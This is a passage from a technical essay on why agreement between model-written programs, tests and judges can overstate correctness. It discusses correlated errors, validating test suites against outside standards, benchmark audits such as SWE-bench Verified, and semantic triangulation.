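More generally, let s be the share of wrong candidates that rest on the common misreading, a the pass rate of correct candidates, and b the pass rate of the remaining wrong ones. After n passes the odds have grown by a factor of

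1 / (s + (1 − s)(b/a)<sup>n</sup>).

If b is smaller than a, the second term shrinks toward zero as passes accumulate, and the factor approaches 1/s. With a shared fraction of 20%, the factor cannot exceed 5 however many more tests pass, and with 1% it cannot exceed 100.

The middle column of the table below uses this formula. The last column uses the harsher assumption that candidates built on the misreading always pass, which is realistic if the builder has revised its program and tests until they agree. Correct candidates still fail one test in ten, because some of the tests are wrong.

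| Tests passed, with no failures | Independent errors | 20% shared, passing 90% of the time | 20% shared, always passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 27 | 4.4 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 5.0 | 1.7 |
| 16 | 43 million | 5.0 | 0.9 |

In the last column, the evidence peaks at three passes and then weakens. By sixteen, a perfect record counts slightly against the candidate, because a correct program would probably have failed one of the faulty tests by then. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) analysed this effect in *Too good to be true*, using examples from archaeology, legal evidence and cryptography, and found that even a small chance of a systemic failure makes high confidence very hard to reach. *Too good to be true: when overwhelming mathematics fails to convince*, a post on a statistics blog, calls the mathematics interesting but objects to assuming that it describes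 particular real cases. The same caution applies to the table, whose pass rates and shared fraction are invented.

Someone who trusts agreement can reply that a factor of 5 is still evidence, since it raises a probability of 50% to 83%. And if only one wrong candidate in a thousand rested on a shared misreading, the ceiling would be 1,000, which is enough for most purposes. Both sides can accept the formula. They disagree about the size of s, and only measurements of how often errors overlap can settle that. Valentin and colleagues' results give a rough idea of s. Under the formula, their factors of 1.9 and 2.4 for complete agreement mean that s is at most about 53% and 42%, respectively.

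By the same formula, better evidence comes from tests that don't share the misreading. After ten passes, almost every remaining wrong candidate rests on the misreading, so an eleventh test of the same kind adds almost no evidence. But if the eleventh test doesn't share the misreading and passes those candidates only 30% of the time, one pass triples the odds again, raising the factor from 5 to 15.

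### Looking for the shared mistake in a coding agent

Sion and April tested how much a separate tester adds. Claude Sonnet 5.5, an Anthropic model, built three small services five times each and wrote its own tests for them. One service was for documents and payments, one for room bookings and one for equipment loans. A fresh session of the same model then wrote more tests, starting from the specification before it saw the program. The researchers planted 46 faults in correct versions of the services and counted how many each set of tests detected.

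The builder's own tests detected 85.1% of the faults on average, and the tests from the fresh session detected 95.4%. Tests by GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, also detected 85.1%, so tests from another company's model did no better on average than the builder's own. But Sion and April compared only one pair of models, so they can't separate the effect of a different developer from the effect of a less capable tester.

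The experiment found no misreading shared by a program and its tests, because the builder's programs passed the hidden tests in all 15 runs. The builder's own tests missed planted faults because they were incomplete. In the payments service, for example, a key that prevents duplicate payments had to belong to the user, not to a single login session. The builder got this right every time but never tested it. The experiment is good evidence that a fresh look at the specification helps, but it can't show how often a program and its tests share a mistake. Sion and April think a strong model and precise specifications may have suppressed such errors, and they want to repeat the work on tasks where the builder fails.

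The researchers did find places where a misreading could start. They had deliberately left five points open in the specification for documents and payments, including how to treat capital and small letters outside the basic English alphabet. A fresh session working from the specification alone raised that question in four runs out of five, but the builder never raised it. If a builder picks one reading without noticing that the point is open, its program and its tests are likely to follow the same reading.

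The experiment contained one shared mistake, in the researchers' own software for running the tests. It called every test function without arguments, so any test that needed arguments failed on every program, including the known correct one. This accounted for 282 of the 323 tests that the researchers had counted as invalid. All 282 gave the same wrong result because the same faulty software ran them. The researchers discovered this only because the builder disputed the failures. In one booking run, it explained that the missing arguments had caused them and left its correct program unchanged.

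## The case for testing the checks against an outside standard

A pass matrix doesn't show how many wrong candidates are based on the same misreading as the tests. To find out, evaluators need candidates whose correctness they know from another source, so they can check the suite's verdicts against it. Psychologists faced a similar problem long before language models, because a personality test can give consistent scores without measuring the trait it is named after. They concluded that consistency is necessary for validity but doesn't establish it.

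### Consistency without validity

Consistency is necessary because if a judge gives opposite verdicts on the same item, at least one verdict must be wrong. The same is true when two programs disagree. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), which applies measurement theory to model judges, distinguishes random errors, which make a measure unreliable and can be exposed by repeating the measurement, from systematic errors, which make it invalid and recur with every repetition.

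In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how edits to scientific claims affected the verdicts of seven model judges, which had to decide whether each claim went further than its evidence. Some edits changed only the wording or layout of a claim, so the verdict should have stayed the same. Others changed the claim itself, for instance by extending a result from "this basin" to "all basins", so the verdict should have changed. Human annotators decided which way an edit should move the verdict. At settings where the judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the harmless edits, they changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that mattered. On a test of stability alone, these judges would have scored well, and a judge that gave the same verdict on everything would have scored 100%.

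### Agreement between different methods

In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) argued that agreement between two very similar methods of measuring the same trait shows reliability, while agreement between two very different methods is evidence of validity. Because methods can be more or less independent, they described reliability and validity as regions on a continuum.

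So even on this view, agreement can be evidence, depending on where it comes from. In the rounding example, agreement among ten sessions of one model writing tests from the same sentence is close to the reliability end. Agreement with tests from another company's model is a little further along. Agreement with a table of worked results that the user's accounts department has relied on for years is much further along, because the table doesn't depend on what any model has learned about round().

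One of Campbell and Fiske's examples uses data that Kelley and Krey published in 1934. Schoolchildren rated one another on several traits and took a word-association test meant to measure the same traits.

| Trait | Reliability of peer ratings | Correlation of peer ratings with the association test |
|---|---|---|
| Courtesy | 0.82 | 0.13 |
| Honesty | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| Poise | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| School drive | 0.89 | 0.16 |

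The peer ratings were reliable but barely correlated with the association test. Ratings of different traits also correlated with one another, at 0.63 to 0.78, so a child rated high for courtesy was usually rated high for honesty too. The raters may have been recording a general impression of each child. However, the association test was unreliable, with reliabilities of 0.28 to 0.42. That alone would have capped its correlations with the ratings at roughly 0.5 to 0.6, even if both methods had measured exactly the same traits. The low correlations therefore don't show which method is at fault.

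AI benchmarks have a similar problem. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and examined why some pairs of benchmarks rank the models alike. For benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, sharing a scoring format predicted similar rankings better (regression coefficient 0.275) than sharing a concept did (0.138). When they classified formats only by whether a model judge did the scoring, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the effect of concept disappeared. Two rubrics may therefore agree about which models are best largely because a model judge scores both. The coefficients are rough because the study didn't adjust for general ability, which can make any two benchmarks agree.

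It isn't always obvious what counts as a different method. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, a recent extension of Campbell and Fiske's framework, lists ambiguous distinctions between trait and method among the problems that have held back the statistical techniques derived from that framework. It is often easier to tell whether generated tests use different methods, because one can ask where each expected result came from.

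### How to run a validation study

The first step is to choose a reference standard from a source other than the one that produced the checks. If a model wrote the tests, its solution can't be the standard, and neither can a program chosen because it passed those tests.

Anyone who applies the outside standard should reach a verdict before seeing the test suite's results. Campbell and Fiske reanalysed an assessment of clinical psychology students in which staff rated the students after seeing the students' ratings of themselves and their teammates. They doubted that this had influenced the staff much, but still gave most weight to the comparison between self-ratings and teammates' ratings, which came from separate people.

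Running the test suite on correct candidate programs shows how often it rejects good work. A single reference program isn't enough, because a test may demand some incidental feature of that program, such as the name of a helper function, and only a correct program written differently would expose the fault.

Running a suite on wrong candidates measures how well it detects faults. These candidates should come from several sources, such as different models, human programmers, the project's own past bugs and planted faults. A suite can catch nearly every fault of one kind and miss most of another, so an average detection rate may mean little unless the study also reports the rate for each source. The sources should include the model whose work the suite will judge, because tests written by a model may be worst at catching that model's own mistakes.

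The study should then report false rejections and the detection rate as two numbers, each with an interval. Small samples are less informative than they look. Suppose a suite catches all 30 of the wrong candidates in a study. If it really missed a fraction m of such candidates, the probability of this result would be

P(catches all 30) = (1 − m)<sup>30</sup>.

If the checks miss 10% of wrong candidates (m = 10%), the chance that they catch all 30 is about 4%. A perfect result on 30 wrong candidates therefore makes a miss rate above 10% unlikely, but a rate of 8% or 9% remains quite possible. As a rule of thumb, after n successes and no failures, the upper 95% limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, so a limit of 1% requires about 300 wrong candidates with no misses.

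That calculation assumes that the candidates are independent. If the 300 programs are ten attempts at each of 30 tasks, and all ten attempts at a task contain the same mistake, they provide no more information than 30 programs would. Rao and Callison-Burch declined to put an ordinary interval on one of their results because several grading decisions concerned the same student's answer and so were not independent. One remedy is to resample whole groups when computing the interval. Desai and colleagues resampled families of related models, and a study of test suites could resample tasks.

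### What the error rates mean in use

Suppose a validation study finds that a suite rejects 90% of wrong candidates and 30% of correct ones. A model then produces 1,000 programs, of which 80% are correct:

| | Suite accepts | Suite rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct programs | 560 | 240 | 800 |
| Wrong programs | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| Total | 580 | 420 | 1,000 |

The suite accepts 580 programs, of which 560 (97%) are correct. But it rejects 420, of which 240 (57%) are also correct. The suite would work well for someone who needs one working program, but training a model to avoid whatever it rejects would penalise correct programs more often than wrong ones.

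A single accuracy figure would not show this difference. The suite gives the right verdict on 740 programs, or 74%, which is worse than the 80% it would get by accepting everything. Yet the programs it accepts are much better than the unfiltered ones.

The percentages also depend on which model wrote the programs. If 20% of the programs were correct, the same suite would accept 140 correct programs and 80 wrong ones, so 64% of the accepted programs would be correct, compared with 8% of the rejected ones. The false rejection and detection rates are more likely than these percentages to carry over to another model, provided its programs resemble the ones in the validation study.

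Knowing both rates also makes it possible to correct a benchmark score. If a fraction c of a model's answers are correct, this suite accepts

0.7c + 0.1(1 − c)

of them. The model in the table would therefore score 58% even though 80% of its programs are correct. Working backwards, c = (0.58 − 0.1)/(0.7 − 0.1) = 0.8. Without a validation study, nobody could tell whether a score of 58% came from a weak model or from a harsh suite.

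### Comparing generated tests with true rankings

In *Scoring Verifiers*, Ficek, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) used existing tests to measure how well generated tests rank programs. They asked GPT-4o for some correct programs and some somewhat incorrect ones, and for the incorrect ones they suggested mistakes, such as failing to handle negative numbers. They then ran the programs on large sets of existing tests, averaging 764 per HumanEval problem and 109 per MBPP problem. For each problem, they kept five programs, including a correct one, with scores spread as evenly as possible from top to bottom, and used those scores as the true ranking.

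Thirteen models then wrote ten tests per problem, and the share of these tests that each program passed gave a second ranking to compare with the first. Another four models ranked the programs without writing any tests. The table shows results for four of the thirteen. The first two numeric columns show how often the correct program ranked first on a model's tests; guessing would put it first 20% of the time. The last two show the average rank correlation between the test-based ranking and the true ranking.

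| Model that wrote the tests | First place, HumanEval | First place, MBPP | Correlation, HumanEval | Correlation, MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 48.5% | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4o | 76.8% | 70.8% | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.8% | 77.5% | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| o3-mini | 88.2% | 79.9% | 0.85 | 0.78 |

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, but ten tests from the better ones still gave a lot of information about which program was correct. Every model that Ficek and colleagues tried wrote less useful tests when the prompt included a program that might be wrong, which is a reason to write tests before looking at the candidate programs.

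Generated tests can rank programs well and still reject many correct ones. Suppose two of ten tests are faulty, the correct program fails both, and no other program passes more than six. The correct program still ranks first with eight passes, but a rule that requires all ten would reject it. First place in this study therefore supports using generated tests to choose among programs, but it is much weaker evidence for requiring every program to pass them.

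The wrong candidates were also unusual. GPT-4o wrote nearly all of them, including some it made wrong on purpose, and because their scores were spread evenly, many were easy to tell from the correct program. A tester that spots a missing last element may do worse on mistakes that a capable model makes unintentionally.

The results also changed with the standard. Tests written by Qwen2.5-Coder-32B ranked the correct program first on 89.0% of problems when the true ranking came from HumanEval's original tests, about ten per problem, and on 79.1% when it came from the larger set. The candidate programs also differed, so the stricter standard may not account for the whole drop.

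### When the standard itself is wrong

Testing checks against an outside standard assumes that the standard is right, and the history of SWE-bench Verified gives good reason to doubt that. The benchmark has 500 problems from real Python projects. A model reads a description of a problem and edits the code, and it succeeds if the edited code passes hidden tests from the original human fix. OpenAI built the set in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 problems, partly to weed out unfair tests.

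OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that many unfair tests remained. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems, and 59.4% had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular implementation. In one, the tests imported a function called get_annotation, which the description never mentioned, so many valid solutions failed before any test could run. In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that the description left out. One description asked for a single repair to a mathematical function, but the tests checked all three repairs that the human programmer had made together. Another 5.1% had other flaws.

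The 59.4% figure covers only 138 problems, which OpenAI chose because its o3 model had failed to solve them consistently in 64 attempts. Unfair tests are one cause of such failures, so the figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. If the reviewers were right, at least 82 of the full 500 problems, or 16%, are flawed. An audit of failures is also more likely to find tests that are too strict than tests that are too lenient, because models are more likely to pass problems with lenient tests.

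OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, counted 200 of them as broken, and a separate review by five engineers per task counted 249. This time, some tests were too strict and others checked too little. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the issue the engineers named most often was that the tests check too little, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. The other 445 tasks didn't get the deeper review, so the 30% estimate could be too low.

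These audits come from a company whose own models score lower when tests are too strict. But the first audit identifies individual problems that anyone can look up, and its two examples are convincing.

The faulty tests weaken the idea that a human-made standard is safe by default. They also don't support trusting agreement, because they agreed perfectly with the human fix. The tests and the fix were part of the same change to the project, so they shared its function names and scope. The engineers found the faults by comparing the tests with a separate source, the description that the model had received.

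A standard can also lose its independence after publication. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description. For one of these problems, the tests required a parameter called edit_only, and the model's reasoning included details from the project's release notes. A model that remembers a benchmark's solutions could write tests that match the benchmark without working them out from the request.

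### Using an imperfect standard

Errors in the standard can make a suite look worse or better than it is, depending on whether the suite shares them. In the earlier example of 800 correct and 200 wrong programs, suppose the standard mislabels 40 of the correct ones as wrong. A perfect suite accepts those 40, so it appears to catch only 200 of 240 wrong programs, a detection rate of 83%. A suite that makes the same 40 mistakes as the standard, and no others, appears perfect even though it rejects 5% of the correct programs.

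Reviewers should therefore examine a random sample of the cases where the suite and the standard agree, as well as the cases where they disagree. Reviewing only the disagreements would show that the perfect suite is correct, but it would miss the 40 shared mistakes, which count as agreements. In the second case, 40 of the 1,000 agreements are wrong, so a random sample of 75 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

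It also helps to test the outside standard on cases where a separate source has already supplied the answer. The research organisation METR (2026) did this when it compared SWE-bench Verified's tests with the judgement of project maintainers. Four maintainers reviewed 296 changes written by AI models and 47 human changes that the projects had already accepted, without being told which were which. They approved only 68% of the human changes. METR therefore divides each model's approval rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% approval rate gets an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, the models' test scores were still about 24 percentage points higher than their scores from the maintainers, compared with 35 points before.

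Dividing by 68% is a special case of the score correction above. It assumes that maintainers never approve a bad change, and that they approve good changes at the same rate whether a person or a model wrote them. The 68% baseline is also uncertain. With 47 changes, its 95% interval runs from about 54% to 80%, which would put the adjusted score for a 34% approval rate between 43% and 63%. METR acknowledges that its own intervals don't account for this uncertainty.

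METR also had maintainers review 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems. The tests had rejected a valid change on only one problem. That seems inconsistent with OpenAI's audit, but the sample is small, and an exact 95% confidence interval for 1 in 27 reaches 19%. The two reviews also used different standards, since maintainers turn down working code for poor style, while OpenAI's engineers asked whether the tests would reject code that works. Anyone running a validation study has to choose which standard defines "correct" before counting errors.

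When no cases have known answers, a second set of labels can at least measure how reliable the standard is. Rao and Callison-Burch built a set of 100 chatbot conversations with synthetic reference labels, and a second annotation of 50 of them agreed with those labels at a kappa of 0.69. When a judge disagrees with labels like these, the error may be in the labels.

Finally, a crude rule that can't measure the right thing should do badly against a good standard. Chen, Chen and colleagues built predictors that used only the surface form of answers, such as their length, and tried them on five public sets of labels. When given answers in pairs, the predictors reproduced between 55% and 67% of the labels, compared with about half for guessing. On RewardBench, which came before RewardBench 2, choosing the shorter answer matched the label 59.7% of the time. A judge could agree with those labels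 partly for the same reason, so its score should be compared with the crude rule's score rather than with zero.

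## Do different models and different attempts fail on the same cases?

The value of agreement depends on how often errors overlap. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) measured this overlap in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* by having twelve models write programs for 224 contest problems. For each problem, each model wrote five programs for every combination of five programming languages and three prompts. One prompt asked only for a program, another asked the model to reason step by step, and the third asked for an unconventional solution. The researchers left out problems that were very easy or very hard for these models, and discarded the 41% of programs that failed any of three basic tests.

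### How much a majority vote gains

One study measured overlap by comparing the tests that two programs failed. Suppose two programs each fail three tests out of ten. If the failures fell at random, the programs would share 0.9 failures on average (3 × 3 / 10). The score is the number of standard deviations by which the actual number of shared failures exceeds this average, so two shared failures score 1.6 and three score 3.0. The average score was 2.04 on ordinary inputs and 3.39 on edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows. Part of that difference arises because the score grows with the number of tests, and each problem had about twice as many edge cases as ordinary inputs.

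They also simulated majority votes among three or five programs. A group passes a test if most of its programs pass it, and counts as correct only if it passes every test. They defined the value of voting as

(reliability of the vote − average reliability of its members) / (reliability expected if failures were independent − average reliability of its members).

Voting among three programs removed about 43% of the failures it would have removed if the programs had failed independently, and voting among five removed about 44%. When one model wrote all the programs, these figures fell to about 27% and 24%.

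Average reliability rose from 0.88 for a single program to 0.91 for a vote among five. Failures therefore fell from about 120 to 90 per 1,000 cases, but would have fallen to roughly 50 if the programs had failed independently. These absolute figures are less certain than the ratios, because only about 68% of the retained programs passed every test, which is hard to reconcile with an average reliability of 0.88.

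In a manual inspection of about 650 faulty programs, different test results didn't always mean different mistakes. On one problem about connections in a grid, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most made the same mistake of relying on totals, such as the grid's size, and ignoring its layout. Varied failures in a pass matrix therefore may not show independence.

Nogueira and colleagues didn't test the largest frontier models. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, used newer systems, but on only one task, the anti-missile program from Knight and Leveson's experiment. Of 69 combinations of agent, model and language, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 acceptance tests. On a million further inputs, 27 of those 48 programs never failed. But two or more of the 48 failed together on 429 inputs, when about 115 would be expected if they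 failed independently.

Most of the faulty programs made the same geometry mistake. They had to find the smallest circle containing three points, but computed the circle that passes through all three, which is larger when the points form an obtuse triangle. This mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several agents.

Having programs vote in groups of three reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. However, more than half of the 387 comes from one very poor program, which is easy to outvote. The share with no failures rose only from 56% of single programs to 68% of groups of three.

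### When two models are wrong in the same way

When models fail on the same case, their agreement is misleading only if their wrong outputs match. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often they match on multiple-choice questions, as part of a study of more than 350 models.

| Leaderboard | Models | Same answer when both are wrong | Chance level |
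|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |

The chance level assumes that models choose evenly among the wrong options. It is easy to exceed because some wrong options are more tempting than others, and people might exceed it too.

Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more correlated errors. So did more accurate models, even after allowing for such factors. On Helm, sharing a company added about 2 percentage points to the matching rate, while one standard deviation of extra accuracy in either model added about 5.

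Errors in the answer key could explain part of this trend. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions on which all 37 of its models were marked wrong, and found that some of the models' agreement came from flaws in the test. As models improve, they make fewer real mistakes, so flawed questions account for a larger share of the answers marked wrong.

The 60% figure also doesn't measure how often two models are wrong on the same question. Suppose two models are each right on 80% of questions and give matching answers on 60% of the questions they both get wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 4% of questions, and a matching answer is right 96% of the time. If both are wrong on 15% of questions, a matching answer is right only 89% of the time. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) accounts for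 both how often models fail together and how often their wrong answers match, by counting matching wrong answers as a share of all cases in which at least one model is wrong. In this example, that share is 7% when errors are independent and 36% when both models are wrong on 15% of questions.

Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the key for grading other models. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the grading model, especially those from the same company, because any wrong answers they shared with it were marked correct.

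### Fifty attempts by one model

The easiest way to test for agreement is to ask a single model the same question repeatedly. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate course collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult four-option science questions, and AIME, a mathematics competition with whole-number answers.

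Each set of answers in this study is one participant's 50 answers to one question, from one model with one style of prompt. A set's agreement is the share of its answers that match the most common one. Across twelve combinations of model, prompt style and question set, the correlation between agreement and whether the most common answer was right ranged from 0.20 to 0.59. The 5,300 sets of answers cover only 394 different questions.

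GPT-4.1, the largest model in the study, was the most consistent on GPQA. In 77% of its entries there, at least 80% of the answers agreed. Its most common answer was wrong in 48% of those high-agreement entries, compared with 52% of all entries. High agreement therefore multiplied the odds of a correct answer by only about 1.2. In Valentin and colleagues' experiments, complete agreement among ten programs multiplied the odds by 1.9 and 2.4.

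High agreement was more informative for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. The most common answer was right in 58% of entries overall and in 72% of those with high agreement, which raises the odds of a right answer by a factor of 1.9. A single rule for converting agreement into confidence would therefore be wrong for at least one of these models.

GPT-4.1 is no longer a frontier model, and the main study included no models trained to reason before answering. Ding ran a smaller check on newer Claude models from Anthropic, with ten answers to each of 48 GPQA questions. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions and was wrong on 36% of those. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on 20% of its high-agreement questions. The samples are small, but they also suggest that the most consistent model isn't necessarily the most accurate when its answers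 agree.

Some of the agreement depended on the order of the options. When Ding shuffled them, GPT-4.1's most common answer had the same content as before on 56% of questions, and GPT-4.1 mini's on only 35%. Fifty identical answer letters can therefore reflect an option's position as well as its content. Ding also notes that a few GPQA questions look ambiguous or mislabelled, which would make some correct answers count as confident errors.

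More samples don't help if a model keeps giving the same wrong answer. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), GPT-5 got 97.4% on a 77-question law school admission test, and a majority vote among five attempts gave the same score. The leading models usually repeated the same wrong answer in all five attempts. Agreement was strong evidence that an answer was right simply because nearly all the answers were right, but it couldn't help find the few that were wrong.

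### From answers to checks

These measurements are mostly of programs and answers, so they apply to generated tests only by inference. That inference is reasonable for a test's expected result, because predicting one is much like answering a question. A model that keeps giving the same wrong answer will probably keep writing the same wrong expected result. But tests can also all leave out the same case, such as a negative number, and we can't tell how often that happens from answers to a fixed set of questions.

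*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) cites more direct evidence from a 2025 paper on test generation, in which the errors in model-written checks clustered tightly while human errors varied widely. Because this evidence is second-hand, it supports the inference but doesn't give a usable rate of overlap.

The evidence for judges is direct, because their verdicts are checks. Researchers often convert the average correlation ρ between the errors of k judges into an effective number of independent judges:

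k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

| Study | Judges | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) | 9 | 2.2 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) | 10 | 3.5 |
| *SynthAVE* (2026) | 21 | 2.6 |

Adding similar judges cannot raise this number above 1/ρ. In *SynthAVE*, ρ was 0.36, so the limit was 2.8, and the 21 judges had almost reached it. The panel still did better than any single judge in it.

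An average correlation can also understate the risk that a unanimous verdict is wrong. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, all nine judges were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that 15 frontier models were all wrong on 3.3% of one set of 480 questions. That was far more than their average correlation predicted, even when the comparison included only one model per company. There seem to be a few questions that every model gets wrong, and adding models to the panel does not help with those.

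### Another model, language, prompt or context

Nogueira and colleagues compared groups of three programs that all shared a feature to groups of three in which that feature varied. The figures are the gains achieved, as shares of the gain expected if the programs failed independently.

| Feature | All three the same | At least two different |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Language | 0.37 | 0.44 |
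| Prompt | 0.41 | 0.44 |

Changing the model helped most, and the choice of models also mattered. Combining GPT-OSS with Gemini 2.0 Flash raised the share to 0.59 with three programs and 0.69 with five. But less overlap doesn't guarantee a better result, since no combination of models beat GPT-OSS alone, which had a reliability of 0.98. The strongest model alone may be the best choice for getting one correct program, but a different model whose output differs is more useful for finding that model's mistakes.

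Judges also tend to make errors on the same cases. In *SynthAVE*, errors correlated at 0.53 between judges from the same model family and at 0.34 between judges from different families, so using a different company's model removes only part of the overlap. In Ding's small check, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 questions. They chose the same wrong option on ten of them, compared with about five expected if their choices were independent, given how often each model chose each wrong option.

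Changing the prompt did little to make programs fail on different cases, but it can make answers more accurate. Asking GPT-4.1 mini to reason step by step raised its average accuracy on GPQA by about seven percentage points and cut the error rate among its high-agreement entries from 39% to 28%.

There is less evidence on whether using separate contexts reduces shared failures. Sion and April's experiment contained no misreading that a fresh session could have corrected. Nogueira and colleagues sampled programs separately but still found heavy overlap within each model.

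### Semantic triangulation

*Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (Dai, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that changes the problem rather than the model or prompt. A model rewrites the task as a related one that should need a different algorithm. The model then solves both versions separately, and software checks whether the solutions are consistent with each other.

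One such change is to turn the task around. In the rounding example, the original program receives 2.5 and should return 3. The reversed task gives a whole number and asks for every number with one decimal place that rounds to it. For 2, the answer is 1.5, 1.6 and so on up to 2.4. The software then checks three things:

- Each original input appears in the list for its output.
- Every number in that list produces the same output when the original program runs on it.
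- No number appears in the lists for two different outputs.

The faulty round() program turns 2.5 into 2. A correct solution to the reversed task doesn't list 2.5 among the inputs that give 2, so the two programs don't match. The program that rounds halves up passes all three checks.

Under these conditions, a wrong program can pass only if the reversed program contains exactly the corresponding mistake. Ordinary tests are less strict, since many wrong programs can pass the same test. When Dai and colleagues dropped some of the conditions, the probability that a matching program was correct fell by 23% on average.

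An example shows why changing the problem can help. Suppose a model writes a correct program 20% of the time and three different wrong ones 50%, 20% and 10% of the time. Two separate attempts match on the correct program 4% of the time and on a wrong one 30% of the time, so 12% of matches are correct. Now suppose the second attempt is at a changed problem, which the model also solves 20% of the time, but the three corresponding mistakes occur 10%, 50% and 20% of the time. Wrong matches fall to 17% (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.2), so 19% of matches are correct. Wrong matches are most common when the mistakes have the same order of likelihood on both problems, and any other order reduces them.

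Dai and colleagues prove that a suitable change of problem beats simple voting on average, under five assumptions:

1. The task description is unambiguous, although it may allow several correct answers.
2. Programs behave like mathematical functions, with no memory or outside effects.
3. The model treats some problems with different meanings as if they were the same.
4. Some mistakes are more likely than others.
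5. The change alters the probabilities of correct solutions less than those of mistakes.

The proof shows that a suitable change exists but doesn't show that reversing the task is one. The researchers therefore used samples to estimate whether the fifth assumption holds, and it did for eight of nine combinations of model and method. The first assumption is the most restrictive for shared misreadings. If a request doesn't specify how to round halves and the model rounds them to the nearest even number in both versions, the two programs will match even if the user wanted halves rounded up.

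The experiments used GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 30 programs per problem. On 175 LiveCodeBench problems, the probability of correctness given a match was about 16 percentage points higher under triangulation than under the best alternative method. The alternatives included agreement with generated tests. Translating the problem into Chinese or changing a quantity by one gave little improvement, which fits the idea that the new task must require a different algorithm for triangulation to help.

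The researchers also compared triangulation with a rule that accepts a program only if at least half of the samples behave the same way. On the problems that each method answered, triangulation's accuracy was about 7 points higher. It took about 2.5 times as long as simple voting and used 4.9 times as many tokens, the units of text that models process.

In about a third of its failures, triangulation accepted a wrong program. In half of those cases, the reversed program made the same mistake as the original one, often because it contained a solution to the original problem. For instance, a reversed rounding program that calls round() on each possible input would list 2.5 under 2 and match the faulty program. In the other two-thirds of failures, triangulation rejected every program even though a correct one was available, usually because the model couldn't solve the changed problem. Some tasks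 are also hard to reverse, such as those with yes-or-no answers, because each answer may have far too many possible inputs to list.

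## Do a model's tests catch its own mistakes?

If one model wrote both a program and its tests, the program may pass only because the tests contain the same mistake. Writing tests while looking at the program and deleting the tests it fails are both common practices, and both make this more likely.

### Tests that copy the program

A model that sees only the rounding request has to work out that 2.5 should become 3, but one that also sees the program can instead work out what round() returns and write 2 as the expected result. The test then records what the program does, so the program passes whether or not it is correct.

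*Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studied this effect in eleven models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3 8B, on 470 tasks from HumanEval, MBPP and APPS, another collection of programming problems. Each model wrote tests from five prompts, which contained the task description, a program or both. The wrong programs were ones that models in the study had written, and every model saw the same one for a given task. A test counted as correct if the benchmark's own solution passed it.

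| What the prompt contained | Correct tests, average of the three sets |
|---|---|
| Description only | 72.4% |
| Description and correct program | 73.9% |
| Description and wrong program | 47.1% |
| Correct program only | 62.3% |
| Wrong program only | 47.0% |

Adding a correct program to the description barely improved the tests' accuracy, but adding a wrong one lowered it by 25 percentage points. When the prompt contained a wrong program, the tests were no more accurate with the description than without it.

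The description did help the tests expose the wrong program. GPT-4 Turbo's correct tests caught the program in its prompt on 97.6% of HumanEval tasks when the prompt included the description, and on 63.5% when it didn't. On APPS, the figures were 87.8% and 43.6%. Detection can be high even when many tests are wrong, because one correct test is enough to expose a faulty program. But a developer who sees several failures still has to work out which tests are right.

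On code from real projects, model-written tests caught 13.5% of bugs when the prompt contained the repaired program and 7.1% when it contained the faulty one. Those figures cover only 41 of 993 tasks, because the models wrote no correct tests for most of the others.

However, Huang and colleagues found that a wrong program misled a model less when the model had written it. The models they tested are now old, but Ficek and colleagues saw a similar effect in newer ones. Huang and colleagues conclude that generated tests are better at protecting mature code from later damage than at checking new code, where they may "bake in" errors.

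### Throwing out the tests that fail

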